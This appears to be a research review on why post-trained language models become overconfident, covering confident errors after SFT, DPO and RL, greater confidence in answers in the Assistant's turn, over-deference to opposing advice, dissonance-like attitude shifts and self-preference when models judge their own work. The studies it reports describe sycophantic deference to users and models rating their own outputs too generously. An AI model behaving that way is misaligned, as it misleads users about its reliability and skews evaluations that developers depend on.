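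Huang and colleagues' counts don't support their claim that most of the increase in confident errors comes from the changed weights rather than the chat template. In Mistral 7B, confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 1,630 in the post-trained model with the template, and fell to 864 without it, so about half of the increase remained. About a third remained in Qwen3 8B and about 15% in Llama 3 8B. The comparison is also imperfect, because the base models saw two worked examples in their prompt and the post-trained models without a template saw none.

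The exact figures also need caution because they vary within the paper. The increase for Qwen3 8B is 35-fold in one comparison and tenfold in another, and post-training lowers accuracy in one set of results but raises it in another. The paper finds an increase throughout, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

The most informative results come from Tülu 3, an openly documented version of Llama 3.1 8B for which every training stage is available. Longer answers tend to score lower on this measure, but the length of Tülu 3's answers barely changed between stages, so length probably doesn't explain differences in score between them.

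| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Entropy of the first token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| After RL | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

Every stage made the problem worse, including SFT, in which no reward or comparison between answers plays a part.

Post-trained models also repeat their confident errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each of these questions, 68% of the errors were stable, with the model repeatedly naming the same wrong person or place. This undermines the common method of detecting mistakes by checking whether a model's answers agree with each other. Such agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51 in post-trained models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets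 a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Simply inflating every confidence score would not have changed the AUROC, so the post-trained models had lost information about which answers to doubt, at least by this measure.

### The same answer in another turn

None of these comparisons shows whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on the answer being its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this on the MMLU questions by swapping the turn that contained the answer. All six models were more confident when the answer was in the Assistant's turn, on every measure of confidence used. The researchers later repeated the test with GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI.

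| Measure of confidence | Average increase in the Assistant's turn | Range across the six models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 7.0 to 31.2 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 1.5 to 35.4 | 11.2 |
| Phrase | 26.8 points | 2.5 to 46.1 | 22.2 |

The larger Llama showed almost no bias in its stated confidence, while the larger Qwen showed the most. Size alone doesn't remove the bias, since the larger Qwen had more of it than the smaller one on both measures. The bias also appeared on school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without listed options, with average increases of 7.5 to 19.6 points.

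In ordinary use, a model has some reason to trust an answer because it gave that answer. The post-trained models in this study were right about 73% of the time, while an option picked at random has a 25% chance of being right. If the study had used only the models' real choices, higher confidence in those choices might have been justified.

They avoided this by putting all four options into the Assistant's turn, one at a time. Exactly one in four was correct, just as in the user's turn, so an answer's apparent author was unrelated to whether it was right. The four confidences for a question should add up to 100%. Measured by the probability of "true", the total was about 198% in the Assistant's turn and 135% in the user's. For stated percentages, the totals were about 315% and 243%.

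A model would produce totals of this size if it assumed that it had picked each answer for good reasons. It would then be about 73% confident in every one, for a total of 292%. The researchers similarly suggest that the model implicitly trusts its own process, because it would have given a different answer if it had believed one. If this is right, the bias is a sensible habit that fails when someone else has chosen the words. It would do less harm in normal conversations than in the experiment, but it would still make a model slow to notice its own mistakes.

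Some overconfidence remained even when the answers no longer appeared to be the model's own. Moving them to the user's turn removed about two thirds of the totals' excess over 100% when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", but only a third when it was measured by stated percentages.

The result is surprising because post-trained models tend to agree with users (sycophancy), which should make them more confident in an answer that the user proposes. If sycophancy affected the result, it made the measured bias smaller.

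### Other differences between the prompts

The two prompts differed in wording as well as in the position of the answer. When the researchers asked the model for its confidence as a percentage or a phrase, they asked whether "your answer" was correct if it was in the Assistant's turn, and whether "the answer" was correct if it was in the user's. Part of the bias may therefore be a response to the word "your". People often defend an answer when asked about it as their own, and a model that learned from their writing could do the same. This would still be a kind of ownership bias, but it would come from the wording rather than from the model recognizing who had spoken.

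The two conditions also differed in the number of turns. When the answer was in the Assistant's turn, the user asked a question, the Assistant answered, and the user then asked about confidence. In the other condition, a single user message contained the question, the answer and the request for confidence. The follow-up question might suggest doubt and lower the model's confidence, or the completed exchange might make the answer look settled. A useful control would put the user's answer in an earlier message, have the Assistant only acknowledge it, and then ask about "the answer" in both conditions.

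It is also unclear whether models overrate their own answers or underrate the user's. Users who ask an assistant to check an answer are often wrong, and a model could have learned this from its training conversations. The prompt without a template offers a rough reference point, since it attributes the answer to neither side. The average ECE for the post-trained models was:

| Measure of confidence | Answer in the Assistant's turn | No template | Answer in the user's turn |
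|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Stated percentage | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Phrase | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

On all three measures, the result without a template is much closer to the result for the Assistant's turn than to the result for the user's turn. This suggests that most of the difference between the two turns comes from lower confidence in the user's answers. The comparison is only suggestive, because ECE isn't the same as average confidence, and a model may treat an answer in plain text as its own by default.

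If that reading is right, the improvement in calibration could have two explanations. With phrases, moving the answer to the user's turn brought ECE below the base models' average of 0.34. The move may remove a bias towards the model's own answers, or distrust of users may lower confidence and happen to offset an overconfidence with a different cause. The move is useful in practice either way, but its success doesn't show that ownership caused the overconfidence.

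Finally, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not try the swap on base models. They gave those models only the plain prompt, which has no turns to move an answer between. One could write the exchange as a dialogue between two named people and have a base model continue it. If the base model also made a speaker more confident in that speaker's own answers, the bias would come from human writing, and post-training would only have made the Assistant the speaker. Otherwise, post-training would be the likely source of the bias.

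### How training could raise confidence directly

The direct-training explanation needs no representation of a self, and researchers have identified several ways it could work.

One explanation is that the reward itself favours confident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of better and worse answers from a standard test for reward models and attached random confidence scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in these scores, the reward models consistently rated the copy with high confidence above the one with low confidence, even if the answer was the worse one of its pair. When the better answer had a low score and the worse answer a high one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than without the scores.

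Leng and colleagues also found that models' stated confidence was spread over the scale after SFT alone, but was mostly near the top after RL or DPO. Training with a corrected reward model improved calibration, which is good evidence that the reward is a cause of the overconfidence. But their standard RL run also worsened calibration, although none of its training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the model can't have learned to state high scores by being rewarded for them. It must have generalised from something else, perhaps from an assertive tone in its answers.

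Preference training can also make a model overconfident even when the judges are unbiased. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that matched their preferences would favour that answer 70% of the time, but training usually pushes it much closer to 100%. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that this preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. They measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 14% to 20% in four models after preference training.

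The mathematics of DPO helps to explain the collapse. Let Δ be how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than it did before training, measured as a difference in log-probability ratios. DPO minimises

L = −log σ(βΔ)

where β is a constant. The slope of this loss is −β · σ(−βΔ), which is negative for every finite Δ, so the loss always falls if the model favours the preferred answer even more. The push weakens as Δ grows. It is 0.5β when βΔ is 0 and about 0.02β when βΔ is 4, but it never reaches zero. Huang and colleagues continued DPO on Mistral 7B for far longer than usual and found that confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass through the data to 2,409 after eight, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%.

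Xiao and colleagues chose their four models for their poor calibration, and they mention that the official post-trained Llama 3.1 8B did fairly well in their tests. This kind of training therefore risks preference collapse but doesn't always cause it. Xiao and colleagues also found that flattening all of a model's probabilities by the same factor removed between 42% and 60% of the ECE. Much of the miscalibration in these models was therefore a general sharpening of probabilities, which doesn't require a model to distinguish its own answers from anyone else's.

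The third mechanism is scoring that gives no credit for admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a model with any chance of being right should guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling models that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

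p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and a model that is 60% sure can expect to lose 0.6 points by answering.

This incentive explains why models guess, but not why they sound sure. Ordinary scoring gives a right answer one point whether the model calls it certain or a wild guess, so it neither rewards exaggerated confidence nor gives developers a reason to correct it.

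However, the same scoring does affect token probabilities when it is used as the reward in RL. Suppose a model has two candidate answers, with a 60% and a 40% chance of being right. If it gives them 60% and 40% of the time, it scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points on average. If it always gives the likelier one, it averages 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability of giving the likelier answer towards 100%, although that answer still has only a 60% chance of being right. Pretraining instead pushes the probabilities towards 60% and 40%, where its loss is lowest. This may be why confident errors in Tülu 3 increased again in its RL stage, where a program checks whether answers are correct.

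### Which account explains what

These mechanisms apply to different parts of the overconfidence:

| Observation | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities become too extreme | Preference collapse, or RL that rewards correct answers |
| Stated confidence rises | Reward models that favour confident wording |
| Models guess instead of saying they don't know | Scoring that gives no credit for abstaining |
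| Confident errors increase after SFT alone | The selection of example answers, or a confident Assistant character |
| The same answer gets more confidence in the Assistant's turn | A habit tied to the turn, distrust of users' answers, the prompt's wording, or a self-model |

The increase after SFT is hard to attribute to rewards, because Tülu 3 had not yet received any. The SFT examples are a more likely cause than the SFT loss. Huang and colleagues blame the loss, which treats a single answer as the only correct one, but pretraining uses the same kind of loss and produces well-calibrated models. The examples show an assistant who nearly always has an answer, even to questions about facts that the model never learned. A model could learn from them to answer confidently whether or not it knows the answer. This is a form of direct training, but the persona selection model also predicts it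 if the examples fit a confident expert best.

The results on reward models are ambiguous in the same way. The standard RL that Leng and colleagues ran could have produced an assertive style or a more confident Assistant, and steering along the representation of the Assistant could help to distinguish the two.

None of the three mechanisms alone predicts the ownership bias, because each should raise confidence equally in both conditions of the swap. Something must also link an answer's reliability to the turn it appears in. This could be a habit tied to the template, or the internal mark that Li and colleagues found on the Assistant's messages in about half of the models they studied. Nobody has yet reported whether editing that mark lowers confidence in an answer. If it did, that would connect the bias to a representation of authorship. Other researchers study whether models also become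 more attached to an option because they chose it.

### Frontier models in 2026

Companies rarely publish the calibration of their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Outside researchers can test the finished models but usually can't obtain the base versions, so they can't measure what post-training changed in the most capable models.

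Calibration varies greatly between post-trained models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of questions, so post-training doesn't always leave a model overconfident.

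Results for the same model also vary between tasks. On chemistry questions, *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) found Claude Opus 4.6 almost perfectly calibrated, with an average confidence and an accuracy of 84%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had done equally well on the unpublished questions, was among the models that reported 99% to 100% confidence with accuracies between 56% and 72%. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. But when it had to identify AI-generated portraits, its average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). A self-model that added a fixed amount of confidence to every answer would not produce this pattern,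 although the tests also used different prompts.

Models' estimates of their chances may be more informative than their average confidence suggests. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and estimate its chance for each. They excluded 13 and had it attempt the other 87. The estimates predicted its successes with an AUROC of 0.714, even though the selection had already removed the conjectures it considered hardest.

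Models from different developers also differ in whether they guess when they don't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, *Nature*, 2026) told four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, that declining to answer would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. This creates the same incentive as giving 1 point for a right answer and deducting 3 or 9 points for a wrong one. The models abstained more often when abstaining earned more credit, but all four still scored below zero on the equivalent penalty scale, so they would have done better by never answering.

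Newer models do much better on a test with a smaller penalty. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which implies that it answers about 12% incorrectly. When it doesn't answer a question correctly, it therefore gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining. For Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, that share is only 4%. The difference suggests that how readily a model guesses depends strongly on developers' training choices.

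## Commitment to an earlier answer

Post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears in their own turn, but a model could be very sure of an answer and still drop it at the first objection. To measure commitment, researchers have to give the model a chance to change its mind. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked a model which of two numbers was a city's latitude, told it what another model had answered, and let it answer again.

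### Showing or hiding the first answer

The main model, the post-trained Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, chose the right latitude about 76% of the time. The adviser was fictitious, and the researchers set its answer and its stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%. Its advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or was replaced by "xx".

In half of the conditions, the researchers also replaced Gemma's first answer with "xx". This hid the answer from Gemma, because a language model's only record of its earlier reply is the text in its context. A person would still remember a choice made a moment ago. The researchers had saved the hidden answer and its probability, so they could compare the same model with and without knowledge of its choice. They tested 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions.

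They measured confidence from the raw scores x that the model gave to the two answer letters:

confidenceᵢ = exp(xᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/τ)

The researchers set the constant τ to 3.3 because it gave the lowest calibration error on separate questions. If one letter scores 3.3 higher than the other, the model's unadjusted confidence is 96% and its adjusted confidence is 73%.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Seeing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, named for the human tendency to value an option more after choosing it.

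When a model's earlier answer is hidden, some of its changes are only noise, because a model that is 75% sure of one option will sometimes pick the other on a second attempt. With no advice, for example, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its hidden answers and 0.7% of its visible ones. The rise in confidence is therefore better evidence of a bias than the difference in how often the model switched.

The larger Gemma 3 (27 billion weights) and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview also changed their answers less often when their first answer was visible. Gemma showed the same bias on four-option factual questions.

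### Copying, context and authorship

Gemma might have repeated the letter it saw without considering the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8%, so it was clearly still taking the question into account.

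A model could still copy when it doesn't know the answer, as with the latitude of an obscure town. Kumaran and colleagues say copying can't explain the rise in confidence, but they measure confidence as the probability of the letter the model is about to write. A tendency to repeat a letter would also raise that probability.

Another possibility is that models rely more on text in the prompt than on knowledge stored in their weights. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt. This put the facts needed to check Gemma's earlier answer in the prompt alongside the answer itself. Gemma still changed its answer much less often when the prompt showed that answer (17.2%) than when it didn't (33.2%).

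In the most important control, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when that answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. The bias disappeared even though Gemma could see the same kind of answer as before, which counts against simple copying as the explanation.

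This result may also be evidence against a habit, tied to the chat template, of trusting whatever appears in the Assistant's turn. The researchers describe changing only the user's second message, so the answer apparently stayed in the Assistant's turn. If so, the habit can't be the whole explanation, unless an explicit statement about who wrote the answer overrides it.

But the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown. Gemma may have ignored the answer because it had no reason to trust the source, rather than because the answer came from another model. A cleaner control would give the other model the same accuracy as Gemma.

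### Too much weight on disagreement

The same experiments also found the opposite fault. Let c be the model's confidence in its first answer and a the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives the confidence the model should have afterwards:

c′ = c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

For a model that starts at 0.75 and hears opposing advice of 70% accuracy, this is

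0.75 × 0.30 / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 0.225 / 0.400 ≈ 0.56

The model should become less sure but keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice shifted Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should under Bayes' rule, on average. In this example, a shift of that size would lower confidence from 0.75 to about 0.27, so the model would switch answers. The ratio was 2.44 for GPT-4o and 3.40 for the larger Gemma.

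The point at which Gemma gave way shows the same problem. With two options, an ideal reasoner switches only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time when it couldn't see its first answer:

| Stated accuracy of the opposing adviser | Confidence below which an ideal reasoner switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
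|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Gemma usually followed advice with 50% accuracy unless its confidence was above 0.77, even though the prompt specified that 50% was chance level.

Supporting advice moved Gemma only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model overreacts to disagreement but not to agreement. Part of this asymmetry may arise because confidence can't exceed 100%. If a model is 75% sure and an adviser with 90% accuracy agrees, its confidence should rise to 96%, which leaves almost no room to overreact. Opposing advice leaves much more room. Comparing only cases with equal room to overreact would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

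When Gemma could see its first answer, the two errors partly cancelled out. The visible answer raised its confidence and the opposing advice lowered it too far, so the smaller Gemma's confidence was only 0.09 above the ideal on average and the larger one's was 0.01 above. Someone who measured only the final confidence could conclude that these models weigh advice well. GPT-4o's confidence was still 0.25 too low, because it reacted so strongly to the opposing advice.

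### Stubborn and deferential at once

A single self-model doesn't easily explain both faults. A model that overrates its own answers should resist criticism of them. GPT-4o almost never changed a visible answer without advice, but it changed 83.8% of visible answers when the adviser disagreed, so its commitment to them was weak. Hiding the answer raised that rate only to 87.9%. Kumaran and colleagues think GPT-4o was so sensitive to disagreement that there was little room for a larger difference.

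The overreaction to opposing advice doesn't seem to need a self-model, because it occurred even when the first answer was hidden. The model then had no record of its earlier choice and could only compare the advice with its current assessment of the question. Kumaran and colleagues therefore propose two separate mechanisms, a general oversensitivity to contradiction and a bias that depends on the model seeing its own answer.

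Another possible explanation is that the Assistant is a character who is both self-assured and accommodating, and so stands by an answer until someone objects. Post-training could plausibly produce such a character. But one could also describe a character to fit a model that never gave way, or one that always did, so the combination of faults is little evidence for this explanation.

Training that encourages sycophancy is a more specific explanation for the deference. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences determine the reward, may make models defer too readily to users and other agents. Users also have more reason to bring up an earlier answer when they think it is wrong, so a model could learn to treat being asked about an answer again as a sign of error. Sycophancy doesn't explain why a model becomes more confident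 when it sees its own answer. Kumaran and colleagues also did not compare models trained with and without human feedback.

How much disagreement it takes to change a model's opinion also varies between developers. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) measured how often models gave up an opinion about green energy as more of their simulated peers disagreed. Gemini 1.5 Flash kept its opinion until more than 70% disagreed, while GPT-4o mini gave it up at 40% to 50%. This difference between two post-trained assistants suggests that deference depends on the details of training, not only on having an Assistant persona.

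### Confidence as readiness to commit

Confidence and commitment may be more closely related than they seem. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), by the lead researcher on the latitude study, tested what a model's stated confidence predicts. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told that another decision would follow. It was then shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know."

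Kumaran compared how well the confidence rating predicted each outcome using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

gap = AUROC(commit or abstain) − AUROC(right or wrong)

If confidence mainly reflects the chance of being right, it should predict the decision about as well as it predicts correctness, so the gap between the two should be near zero. The average gap for stated confidence was 0.16 across eight models, four of which reasoned before answering. For the probabilities of the answer letters, the gap was close to zero.

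Confidence can predict abstention better than it predicts correctness simply because the model uses a confidence threshold to decide when to abstain. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below 60%, for example, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly but predicts correctness only as well as the model's knowledge allows. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that answer-letter probabilities could explain. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). This suggests that stated confidence includes something other than evidence about the answer, although letter probabilities are an imperfect measure of that evidence.

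This component was also visible inside the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. Kumaran trained probes on the model's internal state just after it answered, before it saw the question about committing. A probe for the later decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66. The two probes used almost unrelated directions (cosine similarity −0.01). Just before the answer, the decision probe reached only 0.68, so most of the signal appeared after the model answered.

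The signal was nearly binary. Along the probe's direction, the internal states formed two clusters. The smaller one contained 15.7% of cases, close to the 15.3% in which the model later abstained.

Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 along a direction for stated confidence, after removing the part it shared with the direction for letter probabilities. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. Steering along the part of the letter-probability direction not shared with stated confidence also changed the decision. Commitment therefore seems to depend on both the evidence for an answer and the model's separate readiness to stand by it.

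If a model reports high confidence and then keeps its answer, both behaviors may come from the same internal state, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence that it believes the answer. They also don't show that this state represents the answer as the model's own. Kumaran suggests that post-training may have rewarded signals that control caution and style without tying them closely to correctness, which would be a form of direct training. Repeating the probe after telling the model that someone else wrote the answer would help show whether authorship matters.

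### Cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o

Psychologists have long studied a more elaborate form of commitment, in which people change an attitude to fit something they have done. In a typical experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion and then report a view closer to the essay's. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people find the conflict between attitude and action uncomfortable and reduce it by changing the attitude. The theory predicts a stronger effect when people feel they chose to write the essay.

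In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or an unrelated one about the normal distribution. They then told it to ignore that task and give its true view of Putin on four seven-point scales. In a first study of 150 conversations, its ratings moved strongly towards the position it had argued in the essay.

The second study, with 900 conversations, varied the element of choice. Some prompts ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. Others said it could choose freely, but that the researchers already had plenty of one kind and would find the other more useful. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations, with higher numbers meaning a more favourable view:

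| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The difference between the positive and negative essays was 1.76 when GPT-4o had no choice and 2.32 when it did, an increase of about a third. To check whether GPT-4o had simply written better essays when it could choose, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin. Adjusting for these ratings barely changed the result. They conclude that GPT-4o has "some functional analog to the human sense of self", but do not claim that it is conscious.

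*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) also found that AI agents were more biased towards options they had chosen when they perceived themselves to be in control. The bias varied greatly in size with the prompt and may be weaker in larger models.

Most of the change in GPT-4o's ratings didn't depend on choice, and it may not have depended on authorship either. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study three times, with the essay either written by GPT-4o or supplied in the user's message. GPT-4o's ratings followed the essay's position in every version, even when it hadn't written the essay. Cummins et al. argue that any favourable text in the prompt makes favourable answers more likely.

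This is a good objection to reading the first study as dissonance, but it is weaker against the second, because Cummins and colleagues did not repeat its test of free choice. They point out that small changes in a prompt can have large and strange effects on a model, but this doesn't explain why offering a choice strengthened the effect in both directions. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answered that new data invalidate the critics' evidence and that they had claimed only a resemblance to human dissonance.

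The effect is uncertain even in humans. The largest attempt by multiple laboratories to reproduce the essay experiment failed, and *When replication fails*, by Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, considers whether the participants really felt they had a choice. GPT-4o showed much larger effects than are typical in humans. It may have followed the behaviour described in psychology textbooks more closely than people do.

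### Consistency, evidence or imitation

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the choice-supportive bias as a drive for self-consistency. They compare it to an experiment in which people first chose between two options for the direction of moving dots and then estimated the exact direction. The estimates leaned heavily towards the first choice. Committing to one interpretation saves people the effort of keeping every possibility in mind, though it makes their estimates less accurate. A similar drive in a language model would be fairly good evidence of a self-model, because the model would have to treat the earlier choice as its own.

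However, a model could keep its answer simply because it treats the answer as evidence, much as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggested for ownership bias. The mistake would be to count this evidence twice. Suppose Gemma is already 75% sure, then treats its visible answer as an independent witness with 75% accuracy, which is about how often it is right:

0.75 × 0.75 / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.90

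Its confidence would rise by 0.15, not far below the average rise of 0.21 that Kumaran and colleagues measured. The comparison is rough because confidence varied between questions, but it shows that double counting could produce a large bias without any preference for consistency. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a visible answer may stand in for the evidence that led to it.

The attribution control counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Gemma gave no measurable weight to an answer from a model of similar size and unknown accuracy, yet it gave far too much weight to an adviser it had been told was no better than chance. A model that weighed its sources by reliability would do neither. Researchers could test the two explanations by telling Gemma that its first answer had been chosen at random. The bias should disappear if Gemma treats the answer as evidence, but it might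 persist if the cause is a drive for consistency.

Imitation of human conversation is another possible explanation, and it is harder to rule out. People seldom reverse an answer they have just given without a reason, so a model that predicts dialogue well would have the speaker repeat the answer. It would also have speakers stick less firmly to an answer someone else gave, which matches the result of the attribution control. The model would need to track who said what, but it wouldn't need to identify any of the speakers as itself.

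Imitation could also explain the effect of free choice on GPT-4o. An essay written freely reveals more about its author's opinions than one written under orders. A model predicting what the author will say next should therefore expect views closer to the essay when the author had a choice. This resembles the persona selection model, with the conversation so far serving as evidence about the character who is speaking.

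Playing a person doesn't always produce these effects. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) used language models as participants in simulated psychology experiments. Agents that followed explicit rules based on theories such as cognitive dissonance changed their attitudes, but a minimal agent without these rules did not in any condition. If imitation explains GPT-4o's behaviour, its effect must depend on the model or on how researchers present the task.

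A direct test would have a model predict someone else's behaviour. The model could read about a student who answers a latitude question and then hears an opposing opinion, and estimate how likely the student is to keep the answer. If the visible answer influenced this estimate as much as it influences the model in its own conversation, the bias would probably come from knowledge of how people behave.

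Kumaran (alone and with colleagues) and Lehr and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so their results can't show whether post-training created the bias. As with ownership bias, it would help to have a base model continue the exchange as a dialogue between two people, especially if the first answer sometimes came from a different speaker. If the base model lacked the bias, researchers could repeat the experiment after each stage of Olmo's training. A bias that appeared after SFT would point to the example conversations, in which an assistant rarely takes back what it has said, while one that appeared only after DPO or RL would point to the preferences or rewards used in those stages.

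## Preference for its own work and its own name

Companies use language models to compare answers from several models, sometimes including the judge itself. The verdicts may decide a ranking or select the answers that developers use to train the next model. If a model that holds on to its earlier answers also grades its own work too generously, the error affects the ranking or the training.

Researchers use the term "self-preference" for three habits. A model may prefer its own writing, speak more favourably of its own name and maker than of their competitors, or recommend its maker's products beyond their merit. These habits needn't share a cause. A model could prefer its own writing without any information about who wrote it, because it writes in the style it rates highly. But it can't favour the name "ChatGPT" on the grounds that it is ChatGPT unless it has some representation of who it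 is.

### Recognition as a cause

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposes that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles from two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then compared one of its own summaries with one by another model or a person. In one test it had to choose the summary it preferred, and in the other it had to identify the one it had written. The score for each test is the average probability the model gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means no preference or no recognition.

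GPT-4's self-preference score was 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. Human judges also liked its summaries best, but chose them over GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time and over Llama's 63%. GPT-3.5 favoured its own summaries slightly on XSUM (0.58) but not on CNN/DailyMail (0.43), and Llama's score was close to 0.5 on both.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to pick out its own summaries, using 500 XSUM articles. On new XSUM articles, its recognition score rose from 0.54 to 0.90 and its self-preference from 0.58 to 0.90. On CNN/DailyMail, which was not used in this training, recognition rose from 0.48 to 0.74 and self-preference from 0.43 to 0.75. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference changed roughly in proportion to recognition.

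As a control, they fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the summary with more vowels. These models fell on the same line, which Panickssery and colleagues take as evidence that the link isn't a side effect of fine-tuning. But the control may show that it is. After training on vowels in CNN/DailyMail summaries, GPT-3.5 gave its own summaries from that dataset a probability of 0.18 when asked which it had written and 0.17 when asked which it preferred. Learning to count vowels shouldn't change which summaries a model prefers. More likely, the model had learned to answer every question about a pair of summaries in the same way. A model trained to choose its own summary when asked about authorship would then also choose it when asked about quality, even if recognition doesn't normally cause preference.

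A test without fine-tuning avoids this problem. The researchers put an author's name beside each summary, either correctly or with the two names swapped. On XSUM, swapping the names reduced GPT-4's preference for its own summaries from 0.73 to 0.32, so it tended to choose the summary labeled with its name. On CNN/DailyMail the score fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama hardly responded to the names.

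### Predictability as a cause

A simpler explanation is that models favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared responses by two models. They first measured whether a judge agrees with people more often when people prefer the judge's own response:

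bias = P(judge chooses its own | people prefer its own) − P(judge chooses the other | people prefer the other)

GPT-4 had the largest bias of the eight models, 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520. Noise in the human votes may account for some of it. People preferred GPT-4's response in 1,960 of these comparisons and the other response in 278. The 278 votes may include a larger share of close calls and mistakes than the 1,960, and even a fair judge would often disagree with such votes.

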